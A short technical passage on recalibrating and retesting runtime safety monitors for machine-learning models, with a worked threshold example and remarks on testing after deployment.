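After a threshold change, the team can usually recalculate the verdicts from saved scores without running the model again. Suppose the highest scores in three dangerous tests were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.55, and in two normal tests 0.3 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 gives one false alarm. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm but makes the monitor miss the danger that scored 0.55. The team needs the scores over time as well as the highest ones, since a higher threshold can also delay an alarm. If the alarm affects what happens next, as when it makes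 a car brake, the team has to rerun the tests.

The surroundings can change without anyone altering the monitor. ISO/IEC's 2025 specification calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically in service. But an unchanged model will usually give the same answers to the same inputs, so the team also needs recent recordings to detect changed conditions. Practical experience with this is limited. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found much research on testing models by themselves, but little on testing them after deployment.
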